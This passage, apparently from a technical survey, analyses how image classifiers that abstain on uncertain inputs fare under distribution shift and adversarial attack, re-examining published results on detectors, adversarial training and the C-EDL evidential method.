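gap at coverage c = best possible selective accuracy at c − actual selective accuracy at c

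Selective accuracy is 1 minus selective risk, and a perfect ranking keeps it at 100% until coverage exceeds the classifier's accuracy. On the blurred photographs, the error score's selective accuracy is 4 points below that of a perfect ranking at 70% coverage, and the blur score's is 10 points below at 40% coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot, who wrote the paper, bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

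- noise in the labels themselves, which no classifier can predict
- the classifier's distance from the best possible one
- errors in the ranking
- chance variation in a finite sample
- imperfect training and distribution shift

A distance between the training and test distributions bounds the contribution of shift. This distance is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions in a chosen family. Total variation distance is one example, with a very rich family of functions.

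Besides the corrupted photographs and the tissue images from another hospital, the experiments included sheared, rotated and moved versions of a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. As the shifts grew stronger, the curves of selective accuracy against coverage fell further below the best possible curve, even though that curve already allows for the classifier's lower accuracy.

The gap can widen because a program makes more errors, even if its ranking is no worse. If a program draws its uncertainty scores at random and answers half its inputs, the gap is 5 points at 95% accuracy and 40 points at 60%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

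The same caution applies to the results of Lehmann and colleagues on satellite images. They used four classification datasets and corrupted the images with simulated clouds, sensor noise and motion blur. They kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained a linear classifier on each network's features. At each severity level, they refused the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy rose on the rest. The gain fell to zero as severity increased, and for a few networks it became slightly negative.

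Part of this decline was unavoidable, because the largest possible gain shrinks as accuracy falls. If the refused 10% of images are all errors, accuracy rises from a to a/0.9, a gain of a/9. For excess AURC, the reference point is a random ranking, which gives about −a · ln(a). The table compares the results under cloud with both values, which are approximate because they are calculated from mean accuracies.

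| | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Largest possible gain from refusing 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Excess AURC | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess AURC of a random ranking | 0.146 | 0.367 | 0.285 |
| Measured excess as a share of random | 26% | 51% | 71% |

The last row shows that the ranking itself got worse under cloud, though it remained better than random on average. Excess AURC alone would understate the change between severities 3 and 5, where it rises by only 0.014. Under sensor noise, excess AURC even falls after severity 2. Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to accuracy approaching chance. This fits the formula, because −a · ln(a) is highest at 37% accuracy and shrinks below that.

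Confident errors explain why refusing the images with the lowest confidence helped so little. On average, for about 10% of the test images, the corruption moved the features more than the median distance and the network gave a wrong answer with confidence above 90%. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on signals other than confidence, such as the distance between an image's features and those of the training examples. Such a signal could catch confident errors, but it could also make the program refuse unusual images that it classifies correctly.

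### Recognising the scanner or recognising the error

Results from fetal ultrasound show that this risk is real. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, wanted a program that identifies whether a scan shows the fetus's abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They took uncertainty scores either from that classifier or from networks trained on the same images to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's body-mass group. Four tasks, eight uncertainty methods and five training runs of each combination gave 160 models.

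Two of the shifted datasets contained scans of the same four body parts. One came from another site with similar equipment, and the other came from African clinics with less advanced scanners. Classification accuracy dropped on the first and even further on the second. Two more datasets contained scans of other anatomical views, to which none of the four labels applied.

For almost every uncertainty method, networks trained to identify scanners were best at separating the original scans from scans of the same body parts taken at the other site. This makes sense because such a network learns to detect texture and noise. Networks trained on body parts did best by a wide margin on other anatomical views from the original source. The scanner networks were slightly ahead on other views from the other site, which Wong and colleagues think may reflect different probes or settings.

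They then used each network's uncertainty to decide when the body-part classifier should answer, and measured the classifier's accuracy at every coverage. On both datasets with the same four body parts, uncertainty from the body-part networks generally gave higher accuracy, even though the scanner networks were better at detecting the shift. The unfamiliar machine had changed the images, but many were still easy to classify.

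The experiment shows that a score that detects a shift well won't necessarily prevent errors. It doesn't show that every good shift detector abstains badly, because the scanner networks had a disadvantage. Their uncertainty contains no direct information about whether a scan shows a femur or a thorax.

Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a score based on how it will be used. If a hospital monitors incoming scans to decide when to retrain its program, it needs to know when the images have changed, even if the program's answers are still right, so a low share of shifted scans passing as normal is a good result. If a hospital lets the program label confident cases and sends the rest to clinicians, it needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, because every needless refusal gives a clinician another scan to read.

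## Coverage under adversarial attack

An attacker may alter an input to make the model answer wrongly or to make it abstain. Low coverage stops the first kind of attack but is the goal of the second, so we can't interpret a figure for adversarial coverage without knowing which kind was used.

Let x be the original input, y its correct label, and x′ the altered version within the allowed distance ε. As before, the program answers when u(x′) ≤ t. Attackers of such a program have four main aims.

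| Aim | The attack succeeds if | Should the program refuse x′? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | f(x′) ≠ y | Only if the label did change |
| Change the label and have the program answer | f(x′) ≠ y and u(x′) ≤ t | Yes, if the label changed |
| Make the program refuse an input it classifies correctly | f(x′) = y and u(x′) > t | No |
| Make an input from an unknown class look familiar | u(x′) ≤ t | Yes |

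Whether low adversarial coverage is good depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a program answers 200 of 1,000 attacked images, so its adversarial coverage is 20%. If the images show unknown classes and the attacker wanted answers, the program stopped 800 attacks by abstaining and gave 200 wrong answers. If the attacker wanted the program to abstain, and it had answered all 1,000 original images correctly, 800 attacks succeeded.

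If the attacker wanted to change labels, 20% coverage doesn't show whether abstention stopped the attack. Suppose the attack changed 500 of the 1,000 labels. The 200 answers could all come from the 500 images that the network still classifies correctly, so it would make no errors but withhold 300 correct answers. They could also all come from the other 500, and then every answer would be wrong. Adversarial selective risk, the error rate among answers on attacked inputs, is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

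How to interpret low coverage also depends on which attacked images a study includes. Some studies include only images whose predicted label the attack changed. Any answer on these images is wrong, so low coverage is good, as it is for unknown classes. Other studies include every attacked image, and abstaining on those where the attack failed loses correct answers.

When an attacker wants the program to answer with a wrong label, the attack's success rate is adversarial coverage times adversarial selective risk. This rate is zero if the program abstains on every attacked image, but also if it answers every one correctly.

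### Attackers who know the abstention rule

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests ten ways of detecting adversarial images against three kinds of attacker, who differ in what they know. The first doesn't know that there is a detector. The second knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained version. The third knows the detector and all its parameters.

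Grosse and colleagues built a detector by retraining a digit classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial images. Against attacks designed for the original classifier, it put 98.5% of the altered digits in the extra class and labelled half of the rest correctly. If we count the extra class as a refusal, adversarial coverage was 1.5%. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained network, it gave a wrong digit for every image, so coverage was 100%.

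This attack looks for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on its size, so a strict enough limit would have stopped some of the attempts. But the extra class raised the average Euclidean distance between original and altered digits only from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%.

An attack that ignores the abstention rule can fail just because it stops too early. Suppose a program answers only when its top probability is at least 0.9, and an attacker who wants a cat labelled "dog" stops as soon as "dog" reaches 0.51. The program abstains. An attacker who knows the rule would continue until "dog" reaches 0.9 or the change to the image reaches ε. Low coverage under the first attack therefore reflects where that attack tends to stop, and is little evidence of what the program can withstand.

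An attack can miss perturbations within ε that would make the model answer wrongly instead of abstaining. The share of inputs on which it finds one is therefore only a lower bound on the share for which one exists. Adaptive attacks take the abstention rule into account to find more of these errors and bring the bound closer to the true share.

Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors this way. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six had already performed much worse than believed against a strong general attack not tailored to the detector. On CIFAR-10, for instance, extra-class detectors had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of the attacked ones.

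An attacker who knows about the detector can still fail by optimizing the wrong objective. Carlini and Wagner report that the most obvious attack objective often made a detector look much more robust than it was. One failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

The extra class is still used as a defence, under the name "none of the above". In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026) took seven well-known attacks on image classifiers and one on a language classifier, worked out how each fails against such a class, and adapted them. Their experiments with the adapted attacks show that adding the class does not by itself solve the problem. An unadapted attack could fail, for example, if its goal is any label other than the correct one, because "none of the above" then counts as a success for the attack even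 though the program abstains. Coverage would then be low only because the attacker had set the wrong goal.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, given unlimited computation, the best detector can withstand adversarial changes at most twice as large as the best robust classifier can. This limit holds even though a detector can refuse a suspicious image without working out what it shows.

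His definition says that a program with a reject option is robust on an input x at distance ε if

1. it answers x itself correctly, and
2. it either refuses or correctly labels every input within ε of x.

Refusing attacked inputs costs nothing under this definition, but refusing a clean input counts as a failure.

Given a detector that is robust at ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that never abstains and is robust at ε/2. It receives an input x′, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from some original x, and proceeds as follows:

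1. If the detector answers x′, return its label.
2. If the detector refuses x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector answers, and return that label.

If the detector is robust on x, the search always finds a point, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector does not abstain on it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and x′ is within ε/2 of x, so the point is within ε of x. The detector gives no wrong answers within that distance, so its label for the point is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on at least as many inputs as the detector is at ε.

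This resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 makes the construction impractical as a defence. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the attacker may shift each by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps, there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. No known shortcut reliably finds an acceptable image when the detector is a neural network.

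The theorem still casts doubt on detectors, provided that a lack of computation is not what limits robust classifiers. Tramèr argues that they seem to be limited by a lack of data. Networks trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images can learn to classify all of those images correctly but fail on many new attacked images. His construction needs no extra data because it reuses an already trained detector. He concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help.

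The reduction also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector answers only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of the one received. Checking this again takes an enormous amount of computation. The detector may also refuse many clean inputs, because it answers correctly only those on which the original classifier was robust.

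### Checking a pair of coverages against the theorem

Many papers on detectors don't report robustness in Tramèr's sense, so he estimates it from the figures they do give. In terms of coverage, his estimate is

robust share at ε ≥ clean coverage − adversarial coverage − clean error rate

where the clean error rate is for the classifier without abstention. The estimate is cautious, because it counts every answer on an attacked input as wrong and may count some clean failures twice. But it holds only if the attack is as strong as any attack within ε can be.

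Suppose a study of CIFAR-10 reports 95% clean coverage, 10% adversarial coverage at 8 brightness steps, and a 5% clean error rate. The robust share is then at least 80%. The theorem implies that some classifier, though too slow to use, gets at least 80% of images right under any change of up to 4 steps. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The study's results would therefore imply a record in robust classification, but a weak attack would be a more likely explanation.

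Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a reported robustness of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robustness at a distance of 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Most of the papers had used only fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account.

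A detector that withstands an adaptive attack may still not be robust if the attack is too weak. Another detector refused at most 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks. Combined with its 5% error rate, this implies at least 56% robustness, while the best known classifier reached 10% against changes half as large. On handwritten digits, the same paper allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Changes that large often let an attacker replace one digit with another.

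For certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, the results for classification and detection are roughly what the theorem suggests. A certified classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4 brightness steps, and a certified detector on 37% at 8 steps. The classifier's figure was 33% at 8 steps, and the detector's was 32% at 16 steps.

This is a reason to look closely at the attack when a detector has high clean coverage and very low adversarial coverage, but it doesn't prove that any particular detector fails.

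### Attacks that leave every label alone

An attacker can make abstention useless without changing any predicted labels. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that raises a network's uncertainty on images it classifies correctly and lowers it on images it gets wrong. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone won't reveal the attack. In the paper's example, a lender approves the loans its model is most confident about, and a competitor could try to make the model most confident about applicants who won't repay.

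On ImageNet, EfficientNetB0, a compact image network with an accuracy of 77.7%, had an AURC of 0.069 before the attack. When the attacker knew the network and could change each pixel by up to 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, its AURC rose to 0.292, worse than the 0.223 expected from a random ranking. With a limit of 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness steps, it reached 0.553. If every error ranked above every correct prediction in confidence, the AURC would be e(1 − ln e) for an error rate e, or 0.558 here. The attack had therefore almost completely reversed the ranking, and nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

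Low adversarial coverage could make a method look successful even when it abstains on the wrong inputs. In the extreme case, a fixed threshold would make the program refuse every correct prediction and answer every wrong one. Its coverage would be 22%, which might look respectable, but its selective risk would be 100%.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain as part of its training. On CIFAR-10, one version answered 64.8% of the images and got 0.12% of those answers wrong. The researchers held coverage fixed for the attack, and with a limit of 0.005, the error rate on answered images rose to 7.96%. The network misclassifies 5.17% of all images, and 5.17/64.8 is 7.98%, so nearly all of its errors were now among the answered images.

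The strongest attack on SelectiveNet targeted the softmax confidence and raised selective risk to 7.96%. Directly targeting the part of the network that decides when to abstain raised it to 7.47%. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that the most obvious attack objective is not always the most effective.

Keeping the network secret helped only somewhat. An attack that used ten ResNet-50 networks as stand-ins raised EfficientNetB0's AURC to 0.185 at the 0.005 limit. It was far more effective against another ResNet-50, raising AURC from 0.070 to 0.437. Averaging five ResNet-50 networks lowered the AURC under attack to 0.279 when the stand-ins were also ResNet-50s and to 0.182 when they were other types. Standard adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, gave no significant protection.

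The attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong, or have another model that can guess well, to push each image's uncertainty in the right direction. An attacker who only wants the model to abstain doesn't need this information, because raising the uncertainty of every image is enough.

### Answering harmless changes

If an altered image still gets the right label, the program could simply answer it. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, take this view. They want a program to answer attacked inputs that it still classifies correctly and to refuse those on which the attack has caused an error. Their formal goal is to

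minimise adversarial selective risk, subject to adversarial coverage > γ

where γ is a minimum coverage chosen in advance. Low adversarial coverage breaks the constraint, while a program meant to refuse every attacked input would try to bring it to zero. If a network classifies 55 of 100 attacked images correctly, the ideal program answers 55 of them under one goal and none under the other.

Refusing every attacked input makes sense when the goal is to catch tampering. If someone has doctored a passport photograph, a border officer should probably see it even if the software still recognises the face. But a program that refuses all tampered inputs is easy to shut down. An attacker who wants it to refuse would always succeed by making a small, harmless change to each input.

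The training method that Sournac and colleagues propose, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), uses an evidential network. Let αₖ be its evidence for class k plus 1. During training, the method searches within ε for the altered image x′ whose log α differs most from that of the original, then penalises the difference:

loss = (evidential loss on x) + β · D(log α(x), log α(x′))

D measures the difference and β sets the strength of the penalty. If no log αₖ changes by more than ρ, each expected class probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2ρ). With ρ = 0.05, a top probability of 0.90 can't fall below about 0.81. Entropy also stays close to its original value, so the decision to answer or abstain changes only for inputs near the threshold.

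A network that met this goal perfectly would answer an attacked image if and only if it answers the original. Its adversarial coverage would equal its clean coverage, so it would score very poorly in a study that counts abstention on attacked inputs as success.

The evidential outputs are not what makes the network robust. When the researchers removed the penalty, accuracy under attack fell to about 1%. (Clean accuracy also fell to 39%, so that network was poor in any case.)

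### What adversarial training does to the ranking

Sournac and colleagues compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used two network architectures and four ways of varying the training images, and ran each combination three times. The main attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that try to change the predicted label, here by altering each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps.

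Plain adversarial training (AT) trains a network to classify attacked images correctly. TRADES trains it to classify clean images correctly and penalises differences between its predictions for the clean and attacked versions. IKL-AT does the same with another measure of difference, and TRADES-EMFF adds evidential outputs. Versions marked "AWP" also perturb the network's weights during training.

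On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, averaged over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT had higher accuracy than AT (69.90% compared with 68.05%) but a worse AUGRC (8.00 compared with 7.85, both multiplied by 100). The researchers cite this as evidence that a gain in robustness does not necessarily improve uncertainty estimates. The figures below separate clean and attacked images to show where AUGRC is worse, and average the results over the four ways of varying the training images.

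| | AT, clean | IKL-AT, clean | AT, attacked | IKL-AT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 84.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Error-detection AUROC | 85.1% | 78.7% | 96.7% | 91.6% |
| AUGRC × 100 | 3.17 | 4.16 | 12.53 | 11.83 |

As the researchers say, IKL-AT ranks errors worse than AT on both clean and attacked images. Its AUGRC is still better on attacked images, because its higher accuracy more than makes up for the worse ranking. Its average AUGRC is worse than AT's only because of clean images.

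Errors are so common under attack that AUGRC depends mostly on accuracy. The next table shows AUGRC split into its two parts with Traub and colleagues' formula, for attacked CIFAR-10 images and the simplest variation of the training images.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC × 100 | Part no ranking can reduce | Part due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 51.6% | 97.5% | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
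| AT-AWP | 53.6% | 96.6% | 11.64 | 10.78 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 93.0% | 12.82 | 11.08 | 1.74 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 93.9% | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 93.2% | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 93.2% | 14.03 | 12.33 | 1.70 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 97.0% | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

EV-AT has the lowest AUGRC because it nearly matches AT's ranking and nearly matches IKL-AT's accuracy.

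In Sournac and colleagues' results, every method separates right from wrong predictions better on attacked images than on clean ones, as measured by AUROC. This contradicts their statement that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong predictions under attack. A plausible reason for the high AUROC is that AutoAttack only needs to change the predicted label, so many of its images may end up just across the boundary between two classes, where the network is unsure.

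The result is very different under PGD-100, an attack that takes 100 steps and, in its usual form, tries to make the correct label as improbable as possible. This tends to produce confident errors. PGD-100 changed fewer predictions than AutoAttack, leaving IKL-AT's accuracy on attacked images about four points higher. But with Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, IKL-AT's AUGRC was worse under PGD-100 (14.06) than under AutoAttack (12.14). If the four-point accuracy gap also holds for Cutout, the formula gives an AUROC of about 75% under PGD-100, compared with 90% under AutoAttack and 77% on clean images.

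AutoAttack reduced accuracy more than PGD-100 did, but it did less damage to abstention. PGD-100 also shrinks EV-AT's lead over TRADES-AWP. In a test that used entropy as the score for every method, EV-AT's AUGRC with Cutout was 0.75 lower than TRADES-AWP's under AutoAttack but only 0.27 lower under PGD-100. With AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, the lead under PGD-100 was 0.12, much smaller than the standard deviation of 1.90 between TRADES-AWP's runs. Neither attack is designed to produce wrong labels with low entropy, and one that was could do more damage.

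The results on CIFAR-100 are less consistent. With the larger network and the simplest augmentation of the training images, IKL-AT beat EV-AT on both average accuracy (47.9% vs. 46.9%) and average AUGRC (17.52 vs. 18.02). It also beat AT on both measures, so the trade-off between AT and IKL-AT on CIFAR-10 did not recur in this setting. With Cutout, EV-AT did better than both AT and IKL-AT.

On CIFAR-10 with AugMix, three of the stronger baselines could answer only a small share of images under AutoAttack while keeping errors to at most 5% of their answers. TRADES-AWP answered 26%, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. They classified 52%, 55% and 50% of the attacked images correctly, so a perfect ranking by uncertainty would have allowed coverages of 55%, 58% and 53%. An AUROC above 90% does not ensure high coverage here, because when almost half the predictions are wrong, even a small share of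 errors with low uncertainty soon pushes the error rate among the answers above 5%.

Ranking the methods by low adversarial coverage would put TRADES-EMFF first, at 18%, although it gives the fewest correct answers. Even these coverages are optimistic for a deployed program, because setting the threshold for a 5% risk requires labelled images from the same attack.

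## A published comparison by three coverages

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, rank uncertainty methods by clean, shifted and adversarial coverage. Their method, conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL), is an add-on for trained evidential networks. They report that it reduces coverage by up to about 55% on shifted inputs and 90% on attacked ones. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues reported SelectiveNet's results similarly, with one coverage for ordinary letters and one for each of two altered test sets.

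### Evidential networks

The evidence eₖ that an evidential network outputs for each class defines a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. Its parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1, and their sum is the strength S. From these follow:

expected probability of class k = αₖ / S

belief in class k = eₖ / S

With K classes, the beliefs and the uncertainty K/S add up to 1. In the earlier example with 40 units of evidence for one of ten classes, the belief in that class is 0.80 and its expected probability is 0.82.

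The strength S measures how tightly the predicted distribution is concentrated around the expected probabilities. With two classes, α = (2, 2) and α = (20, 20) both give each class an expected probability of 0.5, but the standard deviation of each class's probability is 0.22 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, and K/S is 0.5 and 0.05. The first output indicates little evidence about either class, while the second indicates fairly strong evidence that the two classes are equally likely.

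Training minimises a sum of three terms. With yₖ = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and mₖ for the expected probability:

loss = Σ (yₖ − mₖ)² + Σ mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(S + 1) + w · KL

The first term penalises wrong expected probabilities, and the second penalises a widely spread distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat Dirichlet distribution, in which every αₖ is 1, so the third term discourages the network from producing large amounts of evidence. The third term's weight, w, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. All three terms use only training images, so a network trained on digits never learns directly how much evidence to assign to a picture of a shoe.

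### How C-EDL shrinks the evidence

C-EDL leaves the trained network as it is and checks whether the evidence stays the same when the image changes slightly.

1. Make T altered versions of the image that should keep its label. The main experiments use five, with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to two pixels and a little noise.
2. Run the network on each version, which gives T sets of α.
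3. Measure how much the evidence varies between versions. For each class, divide the standard deviation of αₖ by its mean, then average over the classes. Call the result A.
4. Measure how much the classes compete within each version. For classes k and j with αₖ ≤ αⱼ, compute (2αₖ² / (αⱼS))², add this up over all pairs, call the sum q, and take 1 − exp(−βq). Call the average over the versions B.
5. Combine the two into a conflict score, C = A + B − AB − λ(A − B)².
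6. Average the α over the versions and multiply every αₖ by exp(−δC).

The last step multiplies every class by the same factor, so it changes S but not the expected probabilities or the predicted label.

Suppose a three-class network outputs α = (21, 1, 1) for one version of an image and (1, 21, 1) for another. With the settings of the main experiments (β = 1.5, λ = 0.5, δ = 1), A is 0.61, B is 0.01 and C is 0.43. The average of the two outputs is (11, 11, 1), with S = 23. Multiplying this average by exp(−0.43), or 0.65, reduces S to 14.9 and raises K/S from 0.13 to 0.20. If the network had output (21, 1, 1) for both versions, C would be 0.01 and S would barely change.

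At λ = 0.5 the formula for C simplifies to A(1 − A/2) + B(1 − B/2). Neither term can exceed 0.5, so C is at most 1, and with δ = 1 the adjustment never removes more than 63% of S. Barker and colleagues also prove that C never falls when either kind of conflict grows, but they assume that the ratio of standard deviation to mean can't exceed 1. With five versions that ratio can approach 2, for example when only one of them produces evidence for a class. Once A passes 1, further increases in A lower C. This should be rare, because A is an average over all classes.

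The factor also applies to the 1 in αₖ = eₖ + 1. A ten-class network with no evidence has an uncertainty, K/S, of 1 before the adjustment and about 1.6 after it, so K/S can no longer be read as a share of belief, though it can still rank inputs.

### Baselines and data

Barker and colleagues compare C-EDL with seven other methods. The first is EDL, the evidential network that Sensoy and colleagues introduced. Five are variants of it:

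- I-EDL weights the training loss by Fisher information, so that it regularises classes with a lot of evidence less strictly.
- S-EDL makes 50 noisy copies of each input and takes the median of their uncertainties. Like C-EDL, it needs no retraining.
- H-EDL allows evidence for a group of classes, such as "cat or dog", and then converts it into an ordinary Dirichlet distribution.
- R-EDL adds 0.1 to the evidence instead of 1 and drops the second term of the loss.
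- DA-EDL estimates how close an input's internal features are to those of the training images, and scales down the outputs for unfamiliar ones.

The seventh is the Posterior Network, which derives αₖ from the density of each class's training examples in the network's feature space.

Three of the six dataset pairs use handwritten digits from MNIST as clean data, with clothing (FashionMNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), or handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST) as the shifted images. The other three pair CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, and Oxford Flowers with photographs of weeds. Every method uses a small convolutional network trained from scratch, and the results are averages over ten runs. The attack in the main comparison is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the classification loss and pulls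 it back within a limit on the Euclidean norm of the change.

The table shows coverage in percent for three of the pairs. "EDL++" is C-EDL without the conflict adjustment, so it only averages α over the altered images.

| Clean and shifted data | Method | Clean | Shifted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | EDL | 96.61 | 2.52 | 52.21 |
| | S-EDL | 96.06 | 2.41 | 48.80 |
| | R-EDL | 96.27 | 2.34 | 49.05 |
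| | DA-EDL | 95.16 | 2.98 | 28.74 |
| | EDL++ | 94.93 | 1.96 | 16.43 |
| | C-EDL | 94.18 | 2.00 | 15.51 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | EDL | 67.34 | 10.91 | 20.00 |
| | S-EDL | 65.57 | 10.40 | 3.32 |
| | R-EDL | 62.59 | 8.92 | 14.61 |
| | DA-EDL | 43.83 | 20.40 | 21.48 |
| | EDL++ | 60.53 | 6.59 | 2.35 |
| | C-EDL | 54.70 | 4.69 | 1.25 |
| Oxford Flowers, Deep Weeds | EDL | 63.67 | 8.87 | 13.57 |
| | S-EDL | 61.70 | 8.13 | 11.56 |
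| | R-EDL | 64.78 | 2.34 | 1.25 |
| | DA-EDL | 71.40 | 3.76 | 4.69 |
| | EDL++ | 51.73 | 5.61 | 6.94 |
| | C-EDL | 47.50 | 1.78 | 1.93 |

C-EDL's adversarial coverage on the MNIST pair is less than a third of EDL's, and the 37-point gap is much larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 9.5 and 6.1 points). The difference in shifted coverage, 2.52% against 2.00%, is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

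On the flowers dataset, R-EDL looks like the better method. Compared with C-EDL, its coverage is 17 percentage points higher on clean images, lower on adversarial images, and only about half a point higher on out-of-distribution images.

No row of the results gives reductions of exactly 55% and 90%. The closest is CIFAR-10 with SVHN, where C-EDL's shifted coverage is 57% lower than EDL's and its adversarial coverage is 94% lower. On the flowers, its shifted coverage is 80% lower than EDL's. Compared with the best of the seven baselines on each measure, the reductions for CIFAR-10 with SVHN are smaller, at 47% for shifted coverage (against R-EDL) and 62% for adversarial coverage (against S-EDL). C-EDL's clean coverage is also 12.6 points lower than EDL's on CIFAR-10 and 16.2 points lower on the flowers, which seems inconsistent with the claim of a minimal reduction.

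### Averaging or conflict

Most of the improvement under attack comes from averaging over the altered images. On MNIST with FashionMNIST, averaging alone lowers adversarial coverage by 35.8 points, and the conflict adjustment lowers it by another 0.9. For CIFAR-10 with SVHN, the figures are 17.7 and 1.1 points. The adjustment contributes more on the flowers, where it accounts for 5.0 points of the 11.6-point reduction. When the five sets of α come from Monte Carlo dropout instead of altered images, the adjustment reduces shifted coverage on the first MNIST pair from 7.55% to 1.77% and adversarial coverage from 38.81% to 21.62%.

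Rotation seems to help the most of the three alterations. With rotation alone, C-EDL's coverage was 94.28% on clean inputs, 1.75% on shifted inputs and 4.07% on adversarial inputs, better on all three than the combination in the main experiments. With noise alone, adversarial coverage was 42.20%. Rotation may help because the attack fits its changes to the exact position of each pixel, and turning the image disrupts that alignment.

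Increasing the number of versions from five to 50 lowers adversarial coverage further, from 15.51% to 4.32%, and lowers clean coverage from 94.18% to 90.79%. Classifying the dataset took 1.15 seconds with plain EDL, 5.12 seconds with five versions and 48 seconds with 50, though Barker and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

### The shifted data help set the threshold

Barker and colleagues set a separate threshold for each method on each pair of datasets. They compute uncertainty scores for validation images from both the clean and the shifted dataset, pick the threshold that maximises clean coverage minus shifted coverage, and keep it fixed for the test images.

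This explains why EDL's clean coverage on the same MNIST digits depends on the partner dataset. It is 96.61% with clothing, 95.42% with Japanese characters and 92.73% with EMNIST. EMNIST's handwritten letters resemble digits more than clothing does, so separating them takes a stricter threshold. The networks also differ between pairs because of random variation in training, but the standard deviation between runs is below one percentage point, too small to account for a drop of almost four.

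The validation and test images come from the same shifted dataset, so the procedure gives each method a threshold suited to the shift it is tested on. Someone running a deployed program would seldom have such validation images. The procedure also lets clean coverage differ between methods, so some of C-EDL's advantage on shifted and attacked images may come from a stricter threshold instead of a better score.

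Lower coverage is not always better when EMNIST is the out-of-distribution dataset, because ten of its 47 classes are digits that the network knows. If the classes are equally common, as the sizes of the splits suggest, about 21% of the "shifted" images have a correct answer. EDL answers 10.74% of the EMNIST images and C-EDL answers 8.93%, so both refuse at least about half of those digits. The comparison counts C-EDL's lower coverage as an improvement regardless of which images it refused.

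### Accuracy on answered images

Barker and colleagues report accuracies of 91% to 98% on clean data for CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and conclude that none of the methods harms classification. These must be accuracies on the answered images only, because a small network of this kind, trained from scratch, would normally misclassify far more than 4% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy also tends to rise as coverage falls, from 95.88% for EDL to 97.98% for C-EDL and 98.40% for C-EDL with dropout, which answers only 47% of the images.

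Multiplying accuracy by clean coverage gives the number of right and wrong answers per 100 clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 64.6 | 2.8 | 32.7 |
| S-EDL | 63.0 | 2.6 | 34.4 |
| C-EDL | 53.6 | 1.1 | 45.3 |

For every 100 clean images, C-EDL gives 1.7 fewer wrong answers than EDL and 11 fewer correct ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is and how many images of house numbers the program will receive.

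It is also unclear whether Barker and colleagues split the flower dataset before or after doubling it with a randomly altered copy of each photograph. If they split it afterward, many test images have a near-copy among the training images, which would make every method look better on clean flowers than it is.

### What the attack tried to do

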